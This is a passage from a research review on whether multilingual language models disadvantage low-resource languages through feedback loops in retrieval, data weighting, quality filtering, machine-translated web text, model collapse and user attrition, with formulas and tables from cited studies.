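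But the joint stage also added about a million new training questions, with answers in the question's language, and these alone could have caused the shift. The drop in answers found in any language disappeared after further training on labelled questions in several languages. Preferring Telugu passages for Telugu questions is also different from a general bias against Telugu, although it could still reduce what the model learns from other languages.

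### Language preference in current retrieval systems

Retrieval is now most often used after a model has been trained. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Most of the evidence on language preference comes from RAG systems.

Learned retrieval systems tend to favour English and the language of the question. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, tested questions in 13 languages. A retriever found 50 passages, and a second model, the reranker, chose the five it ranked highest. With one widely used reranker, the share of chosen passages in English or the question's language was more than 70% according to the paper's introduction, but around 60% according to its results section.

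This preference would be reasonable if the best information were mostly in those languages. To check, Wang and colleagues generated a separate answer from each language's passages and kept the best one. The average score with Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.9 to 63.6, and the most useful passages were spread over many languages. The method exaggerates the potential gain, because the best of several answers usually beats a single answer even when the passages are equally good. Still, the reranker's relevance scores correlated only weakly with the quality of the answers (below 0.2).

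Other studies measure the preference by translating documents. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, calculate how far a document rises in the ranking when it is translated into the question's language. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) uses this measure and reports nearly the highest possible preference for English documents. Preference was also fairly high between French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and lower between Korean, Japanese and Chinese. This resembles the pattern in MARGE, which retrieved more often between related languages.

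The language model that writes the answer can also be biased toward documents in certain languages. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models answering English questions received two documents in different languages, one relevant and one irrelevant. They cited the relevant document less reliably when only the irrelevant one was in English. For questions in other languages, the models tended to favor documents in the question's language.

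Some of this preference is useful. *MLAIRE* (2026) cites studies showing that people prefer search results in the language of their query. When the passages and the question are in different languages, answers can also get worse, and the model is more likely to reply in the wrong language. A retriever that ignored language might therefore serve a Swahili speaker worse than one that favoured Swahili among equally good passages.

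There is good evidence that training shapes these preferences. *LAReQA* (2020) compares versions of mBERT trained on different question-answer pairs. The version trained on same-language pairs had the strongest same-language bias, and one trained on mixed-language pairs had the least. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) similarly finds that XLM-R retrieves too many documents in the query's language, and that training it to match related texts across languages removes most of this bias. However, another retriever in that study, multilingual-E5, favoured the query's language almost as much as plain keyword search did, even though it was good at finding documents in other languages.

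These results support one part of a loop, in which training pairs affect a retriever's preferences. A full loop would also require those preferences to affect the next set of training pairs. In an ordinary RAG system they don't, because the retriever stays fixed while people use it. A biased retriever can give Bengali speakers worse answers every day without making the model's Bengali any worse. That could change if developers used its results as training data. (Loops could also arise without a retriever, through the way developers weight languages or when new models learn from older models' text.)

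Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a reranker on its own choices, treating its top five passages as correct and the rest as wrong. Average answer scores stayed at 48.9 with Llama and 46.7 with Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training can reinforce existing biases, but they didn't report which languages this reranker chose afterwards, so we can't tell whether its preference for English grew. They also trained it for only one round, whereas a feedback loop would build up over several. All 13 languages were fairly well resourced, so the test left out the languages that such a loop would be most likely to affect.

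## Whether data weighting protects weak languages or sidelines them

Developers have to decide how often to sample each language during training. Rules based only on the amount of text can't create a feedback loop, but rules that respond to the model's performance could either help a weak language or reduce its share of the training data.

### Temperature sampling

Let p_i be language i's share of all the available text. Temperature sampling draws text in that language with probability

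q_i = p_i^α / Σ p_j^α

where the sum covers every language. A power α of 1 keeps the natural shares, and a power of 0 gives every language the same share. (The "temperature" is 1/α.)

Suppose there are 1,000 units of English text and one of Swahili, and the training budget is 1,001 units. At a power of 0.3, the ratio of English to Swahili in training is 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9 to 1, so Swahili's share is about 1/8.9. The table compares several powers, and *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the models that used them.

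| Power | Models | Swahili's share | Times the model reads the Swahili text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | mBERT | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | XLM | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | XLM-R, mT5 | 11.2% | 112 |
| 0 | | 50% | 500 |

A power of 0.3 reduces the English text by only 11%, but it adds no new Swahili text. Reading the same Swahili text 112 times would help the model about as much as reading three times as much fresh text once, according to the repetition formula in *ATLAS* with the same illustrative constant as before.

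Real datasets can be even more lopsided. The mC4 dataset has 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba, and training with mT5's settings repeats the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. When Chung and colleagues trained models this way, the largest clearly overfitted the Yoruba text, memorising it instead of getting better at new Yoruba. A smaller model showed no obvious overfitting until they trained it for longer. A power that suits a small model can therefore harm a weak language in a larger one.

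The method is still in use. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) trains models on up to 200 languages with a power of 0.3.

### UniMax's limit on repetition

UniMax divides the training budget equally between languages, but makes at most N passes through any language's text. It starts with the language that has the least text and gives it an equal share of the budget or N passes through that text, whichever is less. It then repeats this step with the remaining budget and languages. The table shows an invented case with a budget of 300 units and N set to 4.

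| | Text available | Training text at power 0.3 | Training text with UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 140 | 99 |
| Chinese | 200 | 86 | 99 |
| Hindi | 50 | 57 | 99 |
| Swahili | 1 | 18 | 4 |

Hindi gains most. Swahili gets less than under temperature sampling, on the theory that the extra readings would have been wasted or harmful.

Chung and colleagues compared the methods on TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in nine languages. In one comparison, UniMax scored 83.1, a power of 0.3 scored 82.8 and natural shares scored 81.2. UniMax also had the best average at all three model sizes they tried. In the largest model, English made up 47.7% of the training text with natural shares and about 1% with UniMax, but the English scores differed by only 1%. Swahili did better with UniMax than with a power of 0.3, despite having less training text.

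*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) also found that UniMax beat temperature sampling, but only by 0.1 to 0.3 points on two tests. Yoruba isn't one of TyDi QA's nine languages, so these scores are weak evidence about the smallest languages. With a large budget and no repeated data, UniMax would give those languages almost no weight.

### Whether more English hurts other languages

Many arguments for reweighting assume that English crowds out other languages. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with models of 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained on 30 languages. They increased English's share in two ways:

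- With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the average error in the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40% of the mixture. It then rose.
- With 90 billion tokens of other languages and English added on top, English could reach 60% of the mixture with almost no effect on the others.

The harm therefore seems to come mostly from having less text in the other languages, not from the English text itself. But the 60% mixture took 225 billion tokens of training, and a developer who can't afford more training still has to trade English off against the other languages. The results are also averages, which could hide losses in a small language.

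Other evidence is mixed. Chung and colleagues cite a study of 22 languages in which English was one of only four that worsened performance in the others overall, but *ATLAS* found English to be one of the most helpful languages to train alongside many others.

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether the order in which languages are introduced in training matters. Starting with only English, or with four large languages, made no lasting difference to the average error in the remaining languages.

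### How adaptive rules respond to a weak language

Many adaptive methods use some version of this update:

new w_i ∝ w_i × exp(η s_i)

Here w_i is language i's current weight, s_i is a signal measured during training, and η sets how strongly the weights respond to that signal. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The signal determines whether a weak language gains or loses weight.

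Suppose Spanish and Bengali each start with half the weight, and the model is much worse at Bengali. The signals in the table are invented, and η is set separately for each signal so that the higher-scoring language always ends up with 73% of the weight.

| Signal | Spanish | Bengali | Bengali's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current error | 2.0 | 4.0 | 73% |
| Recent fall in error | 0.10 | 0.02 | 27% |
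| Usefulness to the average score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 27% |
| Error above that of a reference model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 27% |

Weighting by current error is self-correcting, because a language that falls behind gets more training. Weighting by progress could keep a neglected language such as Bengali neglected, but only if the model learned so little from small amounts of it that progress stayed low. Models usually improve fastest on material they have seen little of, so a neglected language should soon show large gains and be given more weight again.

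### Weighting by high error

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model for its worst language. Instead of the average error, it minimises

max_i L_i(θ)

where L_i is the error in language i. Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, illustrate the drawback with two models. One has errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 in three languages, and the other has an error of 1.0 in all three. Group DRO prefers the second model, which is ten times worse in two languages and only slightly better in the third.

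Their own method, χ-IBR, also gives more weight to languages with high error, but it limits how far the weights q can move from the natural shares p:

½ Σ p_i (q_i/p_i − 1)² ≤ ρ

With equal natural shares and ρ set to 0.1, the worst weighted average this limit allows is 0.64 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, so the first is better by χ-IBR's criterion. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English.

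| | German | French | Tamil | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sampling, power 0.2 | 29.25 | 31.60 | 16.31 | 21.89 | 24.76 |
| Group DRO | 26.72 | 29.13 | 15.78 | 21.89 | 23.38 |
| χ-IBR | 29.67 | 31.75 | 16.48 | 22.33 | 25.06 |

Group DRO made German and French much worse without helping Tamil, the lowest-scoring language. Some of this may be due to how Zhou and colleagues ran it. Their version of group DRO updates its weights continually, whereas χ-IBR updates them once per pass through the data. Switching to the slower schedule improved a related method by about half a point. χ-IBR beat temperature sampling in all four languages, but by less than half a point in each.

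### Weighting by usefulness or progress

*Balancing Training for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tsvetkov and Neubig, 2020) introduces MultiDDS, a method that gives more weight to languages whose training text helps the model across all languages. For each language, it compares the gradient on that language's training text with the average gradient on test sentences from every language. The closer the two gradients are in direction, the more the method raises that language's weight.

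This could disadvantage a language unlike the others. *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (2021) points out that when many languages in a mixture belong to one family, minimising the average error favours that family over languages such as Mandarin or Finnish.

A weak language can gain or lose weight depending on the signal used to set the weights. Among eight languages in a set of translated TED talks, Korean had the most training text but some of the lowest scores. MultiDDS lowered Korean's weight more than any other language's, probably because Korean is so different from the rest. On the same eight languages, χ-IBR gave Korean extra weight throughout training because Korean's error stayed high.

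But the lower weight did Korean little harm. Translation from Korean into English scored 16.81 BLEU with MultiDDS and 16.91 with natural shares, and translation into Korean scored slightly higher than with temperature sampling. MultiDDS also gradually gave more weight to the languages with the least text. In a second set of eight languages, Belarusian, which had only 4,500 sentence pairs, scored 19.11 with MultiDDS, up from 17.17 with natural shares.

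Developers can also change which languages the method optimizes for. When Wang, Tsvetkov and Neubig set MultiDDS to optimize for only the four languages with the highest error, performance on those languages generally improved, but the average score for translation from English fell from 18.24 to 17.95.

Kreutzer, Vilar and Sokolov (2021), in *Bandits Don't Follow Rules*, used recent progress to choose which language to train on. After each training step on one language, their system measured how much the error had fallen on a sample drawn equally from all languages. When trained to translate 99 languages into English, it spent 11% of its steps on Dutch and less than 0.5% on each of more than half the languages. An equal split would have given each language about 1%.

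The neglected languages did not have notably poor translation scores, although small languages' scores are hard to compare with those of other languages because their tests often consist of technical or religious text. Languages with little training text averaged 31.6 BLEU, better than the 29.5 from ordinary shuffled training but below the 32.7 from temperature sampling at a power of 0.2. For translation from English, the same signal favoured several small languages, and Irish, Kyrgyz and Uyghur each got more than 3% of the training steps.

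*Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) also found that adaptive weights moved towards weak languages. It tested two kinds of adaptive sampling on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Both oversampled roughly the same five languages, all low-resource except Malay.

### Weighting against a reference model

A language can have high error because the model has learned it badly or because its text is hard to predict. DoReMi tries to separate the two:

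1. Train a small reference model.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using the amount by which its error exceeds the reference model's as the signal.
3. Train the full-size model with the resulting weights.

*DoReMi* (2023) reports that this worked better than favouring either the hardest or the easiest kinds of text. But those experiments weighted kinds of text, such as web pages and books, rather than languages. *Data, Data Everywhere* tried the method on multilingual data, where it produced heavily skewed weights. The method scored 15.8 on TyDi QA, compared with 18.1 for UniMax and 17.9 for temperature sampling. These averages don't show which languages did worse.

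The result depends on how good the reference model is in each language. Zhou and colleagues tried subtracting a reference model's error in their own method. One reference model had memorised the tiny datasets of the smallest languages, so its error there was unrealistically low and the method gave those languages too much weight. The average score fell from 22.21 to 21.37 BLEU.

A reference model that is bad at Bengali should have the opposite effect. If the second model is equally bad, Bengali's excess error is close to zero and its weight falls, even though both models need more Bengali text. The first model's weakness would then carry over into the next model's training mixture. This follows from the formula, but the experiments described here did not test it.

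### The closest case to an observed loop

In *XDoGE*, Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) did observe weights that fell and could not recover. They trained small models to find the best weights for Wikipedia and web text in each of six languages, 12 sources in all. As in MultiDDS, a source gained weight if its gradient pointed in a useful direction for all the sources together.

In some runs, a source's weight fell almost to zero soon after training began. The model then trained on hardly any text from that source, and its weight stayed low. Lacunza and colleagues fixed this by giving every source a minimum weight of 2%. The table shows the weights found with a 250-million-parameter model.

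| | Web text, no minimum | Wikipedia, no minimum | Whole language, no minimum | Whole language, 2% minimum per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4% | 12.5% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Spanish | 0.4% | 8.6% | 9.0% | 17.3% |
| Portuguese | 0.7% | 13.2% | 13.9% | 16.3% |
| Catalan | 2.6% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 16.3% |
| Galician | 0.8% | 8.0% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Basque | 7.3% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 19.4% |

The sources whose weight collapsed were mostly web text, including Spanish web text, and no language lost all its weight. Basque, a low-resource language with no known relatives, got half the total weight. This is surprising because the rule rewards usefulness to other languages. One likely reason is that the formula also counts a source's usefulness to itself and depends on the size of its gradient. A language that is difficult for the model tends to have large gradients, so it can score highly even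 if it helps no other language. MultiDDS uses only the direction of the gradient, which may be why it lowered Korean's weight.

The experiment shows that a low weight can keep itself low. But the weights fell when a source seemed less useful, which isn't the same as the model being weak in that language. The update also multiplies the old weight, so a weight near zero would recover slowly in any case. The full loop, in which an entire language gets little weight because the model is weak in it, has so far only been derived from the formulas.

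Lacunza and colleagues used the weights found with the minimum to continue training a two-billion-parameter model. It did slightly better than with equal weights, averaging 45.2% instead of 44.9% on tests in the six languages and scoring 0.6 points higher in Basque.

### When high error comes from bad text

Giving more weight to a language with high error helps only if the model can learn from the text. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Another 50% were in other languages, and the rest weren't language at all. If a weighting rule responded to the high error by adding a billion tokens from this collection, roughly 600 million would be useless for learning Marathi. The error would stay high, so the rule could keep adding more of the same text.

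Kreutzer, Vilar and Sokolov avoided part of this problem by measuring progress on separate test sentences, since high error on training text may only mean the text is noisy. DoReMi's subtraction should help too, because random text is hard for both models.

*When the Weakest Language Keeps Moving* (2026) proposes finding out why a language is weak before giving it more text, and distinguishes four possible causes. It also finds that the weakest language changed during training, so protecting one language chosen in advance can miss the one that needs help most.

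Fixed weights can also amplify bad text. When Foroutan and colleagues went from 25 to 400 languages, average error rose by up to about 0.1 with temperature sampling but stayed stable with natural shares. They attribute the increase to noisy text in the smallest languages. Noise may explain only part of it, because temperature sampling also left less training text for the larger languages, and the increase was smaller when the researchers kept the amount of text in the existing languages fixed.

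### Filters that rely on a model's judgement

A quality filter gives some documents a weight of zero. Many recent filters score every document with a model trained to recognise good text from examples, such as encyclopaedia articles, and developers keep the highest-scoring documents. Other filters keep text that an earlier language model predicts accurately. If the filtering model is weak in Yoruba, it may reject good Yoruba text as unfamiliar, leaving the next model with less Yoruba to learn from.

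These judgements can be biased even in English. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

*FineWeb2* (2025) sets its filtering rules separately for each language, using statistics from that language's own text. With shared rules, a limit on average word length that suits English could throw out normal text in a language with longer words. In test models trained on 350 billion tokens, the adapted filters improved performance. They also don't depend on how well a language model understands the text, which removes one possible cause of a feedback loop. However, the process still relies on language identification software, which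 makes many mistakes in small languages.

Model-based filters can also work well outside English. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) built filters for 20 languages on top of FineWeb2. According to *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), models trained on the best 15% of the tokens matched models trained on the full dataset.

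Many other languages have too little good text to train their own filter. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers* found that a filter trained on many languages often did better than single-language ones, and also beat existing filters for low-resource languages. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) tested a shared filter in 35 languages and found that it also worked in languages it hadn't been trained on. These results suggest that model-based filters can work in low-resource languages, but they cover only a small fraction of the more than 1,800 languages in FineWeb2.

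Filtering too much is a greater risk when a language has little text. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) trained very small models on filtered and unfiltered Wikipedia text in 50 languages, then tested how well they identified a text's topic. Filtering made little difference in most languages, though scores for Cebuano improved by 12%, mainly because the filter removed duplicated articles written by bots. But very large cuts could hurt low-resource languages, even when the deleted text looked as if bots had written it.

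*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that training repeatedly on a small set of high-quality German documents worked better than training once on a larger, less filtered set. German has enough text for this. If a filter kept 15% of the 770 million Swahili tokens in MADLAD-400, about 116 million would remain, and reaching a billion training tokens would take nearly nine passes over them, compared with 1.3 passes over the unfiltered text.

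## Whether weak languages lose ground from one model to the next

Models write some of the text that later models learn from, so one model's weakness in a language could pass to the next. *Architecture for a multilingual Wikipedia* (2020) describes a "Matthew effect" in which languages with more online content get better machine translation. This becomes a feedback loop if bad translations fill the web in a language and the next model learns from them.

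Users' behavior could create another feedback loop. If a model works poorly in Swahili, Swahili speakers may stop using it or switch to English. Developers who train on users' conversations would then collect less Swahili.

### How much web text is machine-translated

Free machine translation has been online since 1997, and much of its output is still there. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated how much by looking for sentences that appear in several languages:

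1. They started with ccMatrix, a collection of likely translation pairs from 32 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between December 2017 and February 2020.
2. They merged pairs that shared a sentence. For example, "hello" and "hola" combine with "hello" and "olá" to make a group of three languages.
3. They removed duplicates, which left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

Of these translated sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages. The percentage excludes untranslated text on the web. The table shows how the sentences changed as the groups got larger.

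| Languages in the group | Share of translated sentences | Translation quality score | Average length in English (characters) | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

Thompson and colleagues infer from the falling quality that machines produced most of the translations in the larger groups. A program assigned the quality scores, which cover only translation between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese.

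Translated sentences in low-resource languages tend to belong to larger groups of translations. These groups spanned 8.6 languages on average for the ten languages with the least text, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation dominates translated text in lower-resource languages and makes up a large part of all their web text. The claim about all web text is less certain because they could calculate the share of sentences with a translation for only the 54 languages with the most text.

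The English originals were often poor too. The researchers searched for 100 of the conversational sentences that appeared in eight or more languages, and most came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners. Someone had probably written these articles in English to earn advertising money and then translated them in bulk. Even perfect translation would therefore leave low-resource languages with a lot of thin, repetitive text.

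The program that matched the sentences also rated machine translations about 3% closer to the original than human translations of the same sentences, which may have inflated the estimate. This bias could itself contribute to a feedback loop, because developers who use such a program to collect translation data will tend to select machine output.

The snapshots predate the spread of chatbots, so the amount of machine-written text has probably grown since. The findings don't extend to the thousands of languages that popular translation systems didn't support. Machine translation can only add text to the web in languages it covers, so this loop is most likely in languages whose machine translation is poor.

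### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

Wikipedia makes up a large part of the online text in some small languages, so its faults can greatly affect training data. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) describes a similar problem in the Egyptian Arabic edition, where editors produced articles from templates and automatic translation without human revision.

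In September 2025, Wikimedia's language committee decided to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia because its quality was so poor. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two had contributed in two decades. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from early experimental translators and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate. Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that many pages looked plausible only to people who couldn't read Greenlandic.

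But editors do correct some machine translations. For *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages*, El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat (2026) collected 4,335 machine translations in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu that Wikipedia editors had revised. Holwerda (2026) notes in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* that Wikipedia has also restricted some paid contributors whose AI translations introduced errors.

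These cases show that machine translation can spoil a large share of a language's text, but none of them measures how much worse a later model became as a result. The Greenlandic edition also shows how important it is to have enough speakers to check the text.

### Replacing human text and adding to it

Model collapse is a loss of quality or diversity in models trained on the output of earlier models. Researchers disagree about how serious it is, partly because they use the term for different things. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. Some definitions count any increase in error as collapse, others require error to grow without limit, and another covers only the loss of rare material.

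In the experiments with the worst results, each model typically trains only on text from the previous one. Real developers usually keep the old human text and add to it. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each model estimates one number, such as the average sentence length in a language, from n texts. It then writes n new texts based on its estimate. If individual texts vary around the average with variance σ², the expected squared error of model number t is

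tσ²/n, if each new batch replaces the old one

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) σ²/n, if each new batch joins the old ones

When the batches accumulate, the newest makes up only 1/t of the text, so its random error has less and less effect.

| Model | Error with replacement (in units of σ²/n) | Error with accumulation (in units of σ²/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 1.63 |

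With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 units. A language with a hundredth as much text has a hundred times the error in both columns, but its error still grows little with accumulation.

However, this covers only random errors. A translator that keeps using English word order pushes every text in the same direction, so its errors don't average out. Let b be the shift that each model adds and h the share of human text in every new batch. If the text has already drifted by d, the new batch will have an average drift of (1 − h)(d + b). The drift stops growing when this equals d, which gives

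d = b(1 − h)/h

The drift settles at about a tenth of b with 90% human text, at b with 50%, and at nine times b with 10%. Better translation lowers b, and filtering out machine text raises h.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers can easily avoid the most dramatic forms of collapse, because they keep human data, add more of it and improve its quality. Some well-known examples of collapse are also fairly mild. When Shumailov and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output, its perplexity rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites research suggesting that collapse depends on how the text is generated and how much human text remains.

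But Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the loss of rare material could disproportionately affect marginalised groups. A model's average score may barely change while it stops using uncommon words or gets worse at a small dialect.

### The argument that small languages suffer first

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse will reach low-resource languages first. They give two main reasons. The first is that collapse removes rare material first, and text in small languages is rare in a multilingual collection. The second is that machine-written text is cheap everywhere, while human text costs money to collect and check, so the machine-written share could grow fastest in languages whose speakers have the fewest resources.

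Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument from rarity. Users usually tell a model which language to write in, and a model asked for Albanian will normally produce Albanian, however rare it was in the training data. The model could still lose rare Albanian words and idioms, just as it could lose rare English ones.

The argument from cost is stronger. Suppose two languages have the same number of speakers, and each group publishes 10 units of machine-written text. If people also write 100 units themselves in the first language and 1 unit in the second, the human share is 91% in the first and 9% in the second. By the formula above, the drift would settle at a tenth of b in the first language and ten times b in the second. A language with little human-written text could therefore drift much further than one with a lot, even if the model made the same errors in both.

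Whether weak languages lose ground depends on how much machine-written text people publish in each language. Jarvis and colleagues accept that if machine-written text made up the same share of the text in every language, model collapse might at first be worse in high-resource languages.

They also use a theoretical model to argue that machine-written text increases the amount of data needed for further progress. In that model, cutting the error to a tenth normally means going from 1,000 examples to 10,000, but it takes 100,000 if 10% of the text is machine-written. They say this may be pessimistic, but a language community that can't get ten times as much text would be the least able to get a hundred times as much.

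Their only experiment is weak evidence. They used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of sentences in several Latin-alphabet languages. English and French started with lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian. After they added GPT-2-generated text, perplexity fell in every language and the languages became more alike. They conclude that low-resource languages shifted most, but call the result "preliminary".

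There are several problems with that conclusion:

- GPT-2 learned mainly from English, so its perplexity in Albanian mostly reflects how little Albanian it saw.
- A model's own output usually looks predictable to that model, so adding it would lower the average perplexity even if no later model got worse.
- The languages that changed most were Swedish and Polish, which both have plenty of text.
- The sample sizes are inconsistent. The figure's caption gives 15,000 original sentences per language and 5,000 generated ones, while the main text gives 16,000 sentences and 2,000 generated ones.

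Jarvis and colleagues agree with Schaeffer and colleagues that severe collapse may be unlikely where human text is plentiful, but their main point is that many languages don't have much of it. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know what share of the text in each language was written by humans, which is especially uncertain for the smallest languages.

### When translated text helps

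Developers sometimes add translated text deliberately to improve a model, whereas the loop depends on such text making a later model worse. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, translated English text into Indonesian and Tamil and trained GPT-2 models on it. They then continued training some of the models on native text, meaning text from ordinary Indonesian or Tamil collections. The table shows accuracy for the largest models, with 774 million parameters.

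| | Native text only | Translated text only | Translated, then native text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indonesian: training tokens** | 4.3 billion | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion + 1.0 billion |
| Grammar | 57.4% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 56.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Detecting toxic language | 54.7% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| **Tamil: training tokens** | 5.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 4.8 billion + 2.5 billion |
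| Grammar | 70.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 86.2% | 90.6% | 92.1% |

Models trained only on translated text learned grammar poorly, and the Indonesian one did no better than guessing. But the Tamil model that trained on translated text and then on native text beat the native-only model on both tests, even though it used half as much native text. It also predicted native Tamil better. In both languages, models that started with translated text made better predictions than models trained only on the same amount of native text.

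The Tamil result is surprising because the translations were poor. The translator scored only 4.6 BLEU in Tamil, compared with 38.7 in Indonesian. BLEU tends to understate translation quality in languages with long, complex words, but 4.6 is still very low. A model can therefore learn something useful even from bad translations, at least if it trains on native text afterwards.

Indonesian toxicity detection was the clearest exception. Velasco and Roque suggest it requires more cultural knowledge, which translated English text is unlikely to provide. For every task except grammar, the models also learned from translated examples, so the results may favour models already trained on translated text.

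The experiment also tested whether simplifying the English before translation would produce better training text. A language model rewrote the English in shorter sentences with more common words, reducing the number of different words from 12.7 million to 9.6 million. Models trained on translations of the simplified text were worse at predicting native text than models trained on translations of the original. The variety of the original text therefore matters as well as the accuracy of the translation, so the repetitive articles that Thompson and colleagues identified are less useful for training.

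In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) studied what models learn from translationese, the distinctive style of translated text. Kunz trained models with 125 million parameters on web text that Google's Gemma 3 27B had translated into English from 24 languages. The table compares models trained on a gigabyte of text. Lower perplexity is better.

| Original language of the text | Perplexity on native English web text | Grammar accuracy |
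|---|---|---|
| English, no translation | 15.3 | 75.4% |
| Swedish | 21.0 | 74.4% |
| Swahili | 22.6 | 72.8% |
| Tamil | 25.2 | 73.5% |
| Javanese | 24.7 | 69.0% |

Models trained on text translated into English did worse than models trained on native English, whatever the source language. The better Gemma translated from a language, the better the resulting model predicted English (a correlation of −0.86 between translation quality and perplexity on translation test texts). Translation quality didn't predict grammar scores, but the source language's grammatical similarity to English did (a correlation of 0.61).

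The effect on low-resource languages could be worse than these results suggest, because Gemma translates into English better than into most small languages. The source texts also differed in subject matter and quality, which may explain part of the correlation with translation quality. Kunz compares models trained on equal amounts of text, whereas Velasco and Roque study the effect of using translations to give a model far more text than it would otherwise have. Translated text can therefore be worth adding even if it is worse than native text.

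### What decides whether translations help or harm

The results depend mainly on translation quality, the amount of human text and whether developers can tell human text from translations. Velasco and Roque knew which text was translated, so they could train on the native text last. A developer using a web crawl usually doesn't know, and may train on bad translations until the end or even favour them.

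Filtering could make real training more like the experiment. Thompson and colleagues suggest removing sentences that appear in many languages, and *Leveraging Corpus Metadata* tries to detect template translations in Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia from the articles' metadata. But such filters can also delete useful text. Removing sentences that appear in many languages might delete a public health leaflet that people translated into 20 languages, and Jarvis and colleagues warn that automatic detectors may remove genuine but uncommon language.

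Researchers could test the loop without waiting for several generations of commercial models. They could train models in one language on the same human text mixed with output from either a weak or a strong translator. They would then use each model to translate the same English articles, train a second generation on the translations, and repeat.

If the loop reinforces itself, the models that started with the weak translator should stay behind or fall further behind. If each model translates better than the one that produced its training text, the gap should narrow. Repeating the experiment with different shares of human text would show how much human text a language needs to avoid falling behind. The models should be tested on new text by native speakers, because a translated test could reward the same translation errors they learned in training.

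### When users leave

The loop through users doesn't require machine-written text. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a service that repeatedly retrains its model on data from the people who use it. The number of users in group k changes according to

users next round = current users × ν(R_k) + new users

Here R_k is the model's average error for the group, and ν(R_k) is the share of the group's users who stay, which falls as the error rises. Training the next model minimises average error over the remaining users, so a group that has shrunk has less weight in that average.

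In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started with 1,000 users each, and the model was about equally accurate for both. Small random differences made one group slightly smaller. The model began to favour the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one had almost disappeared from the data.

In one of their mathematical examples, the correct answer is −1 for one group of users and +1 for the other, and the model must give everyone the same answer. It minimises squared error by giving the average of all users' correct answers. The share of users who stay is e^(−error). The table applies this to invented numbers of English and Swahili users, with 1,000 new users of each language every round.

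| Round | English users | Swahili users | English users who stay | Swahili users who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,700 | 1,500 | 42% | 32% |
| 10 | 1,911 | 1,368 | 50% | 26% |
| 20 | 2,732 | 1,187 | 69% | 14% |

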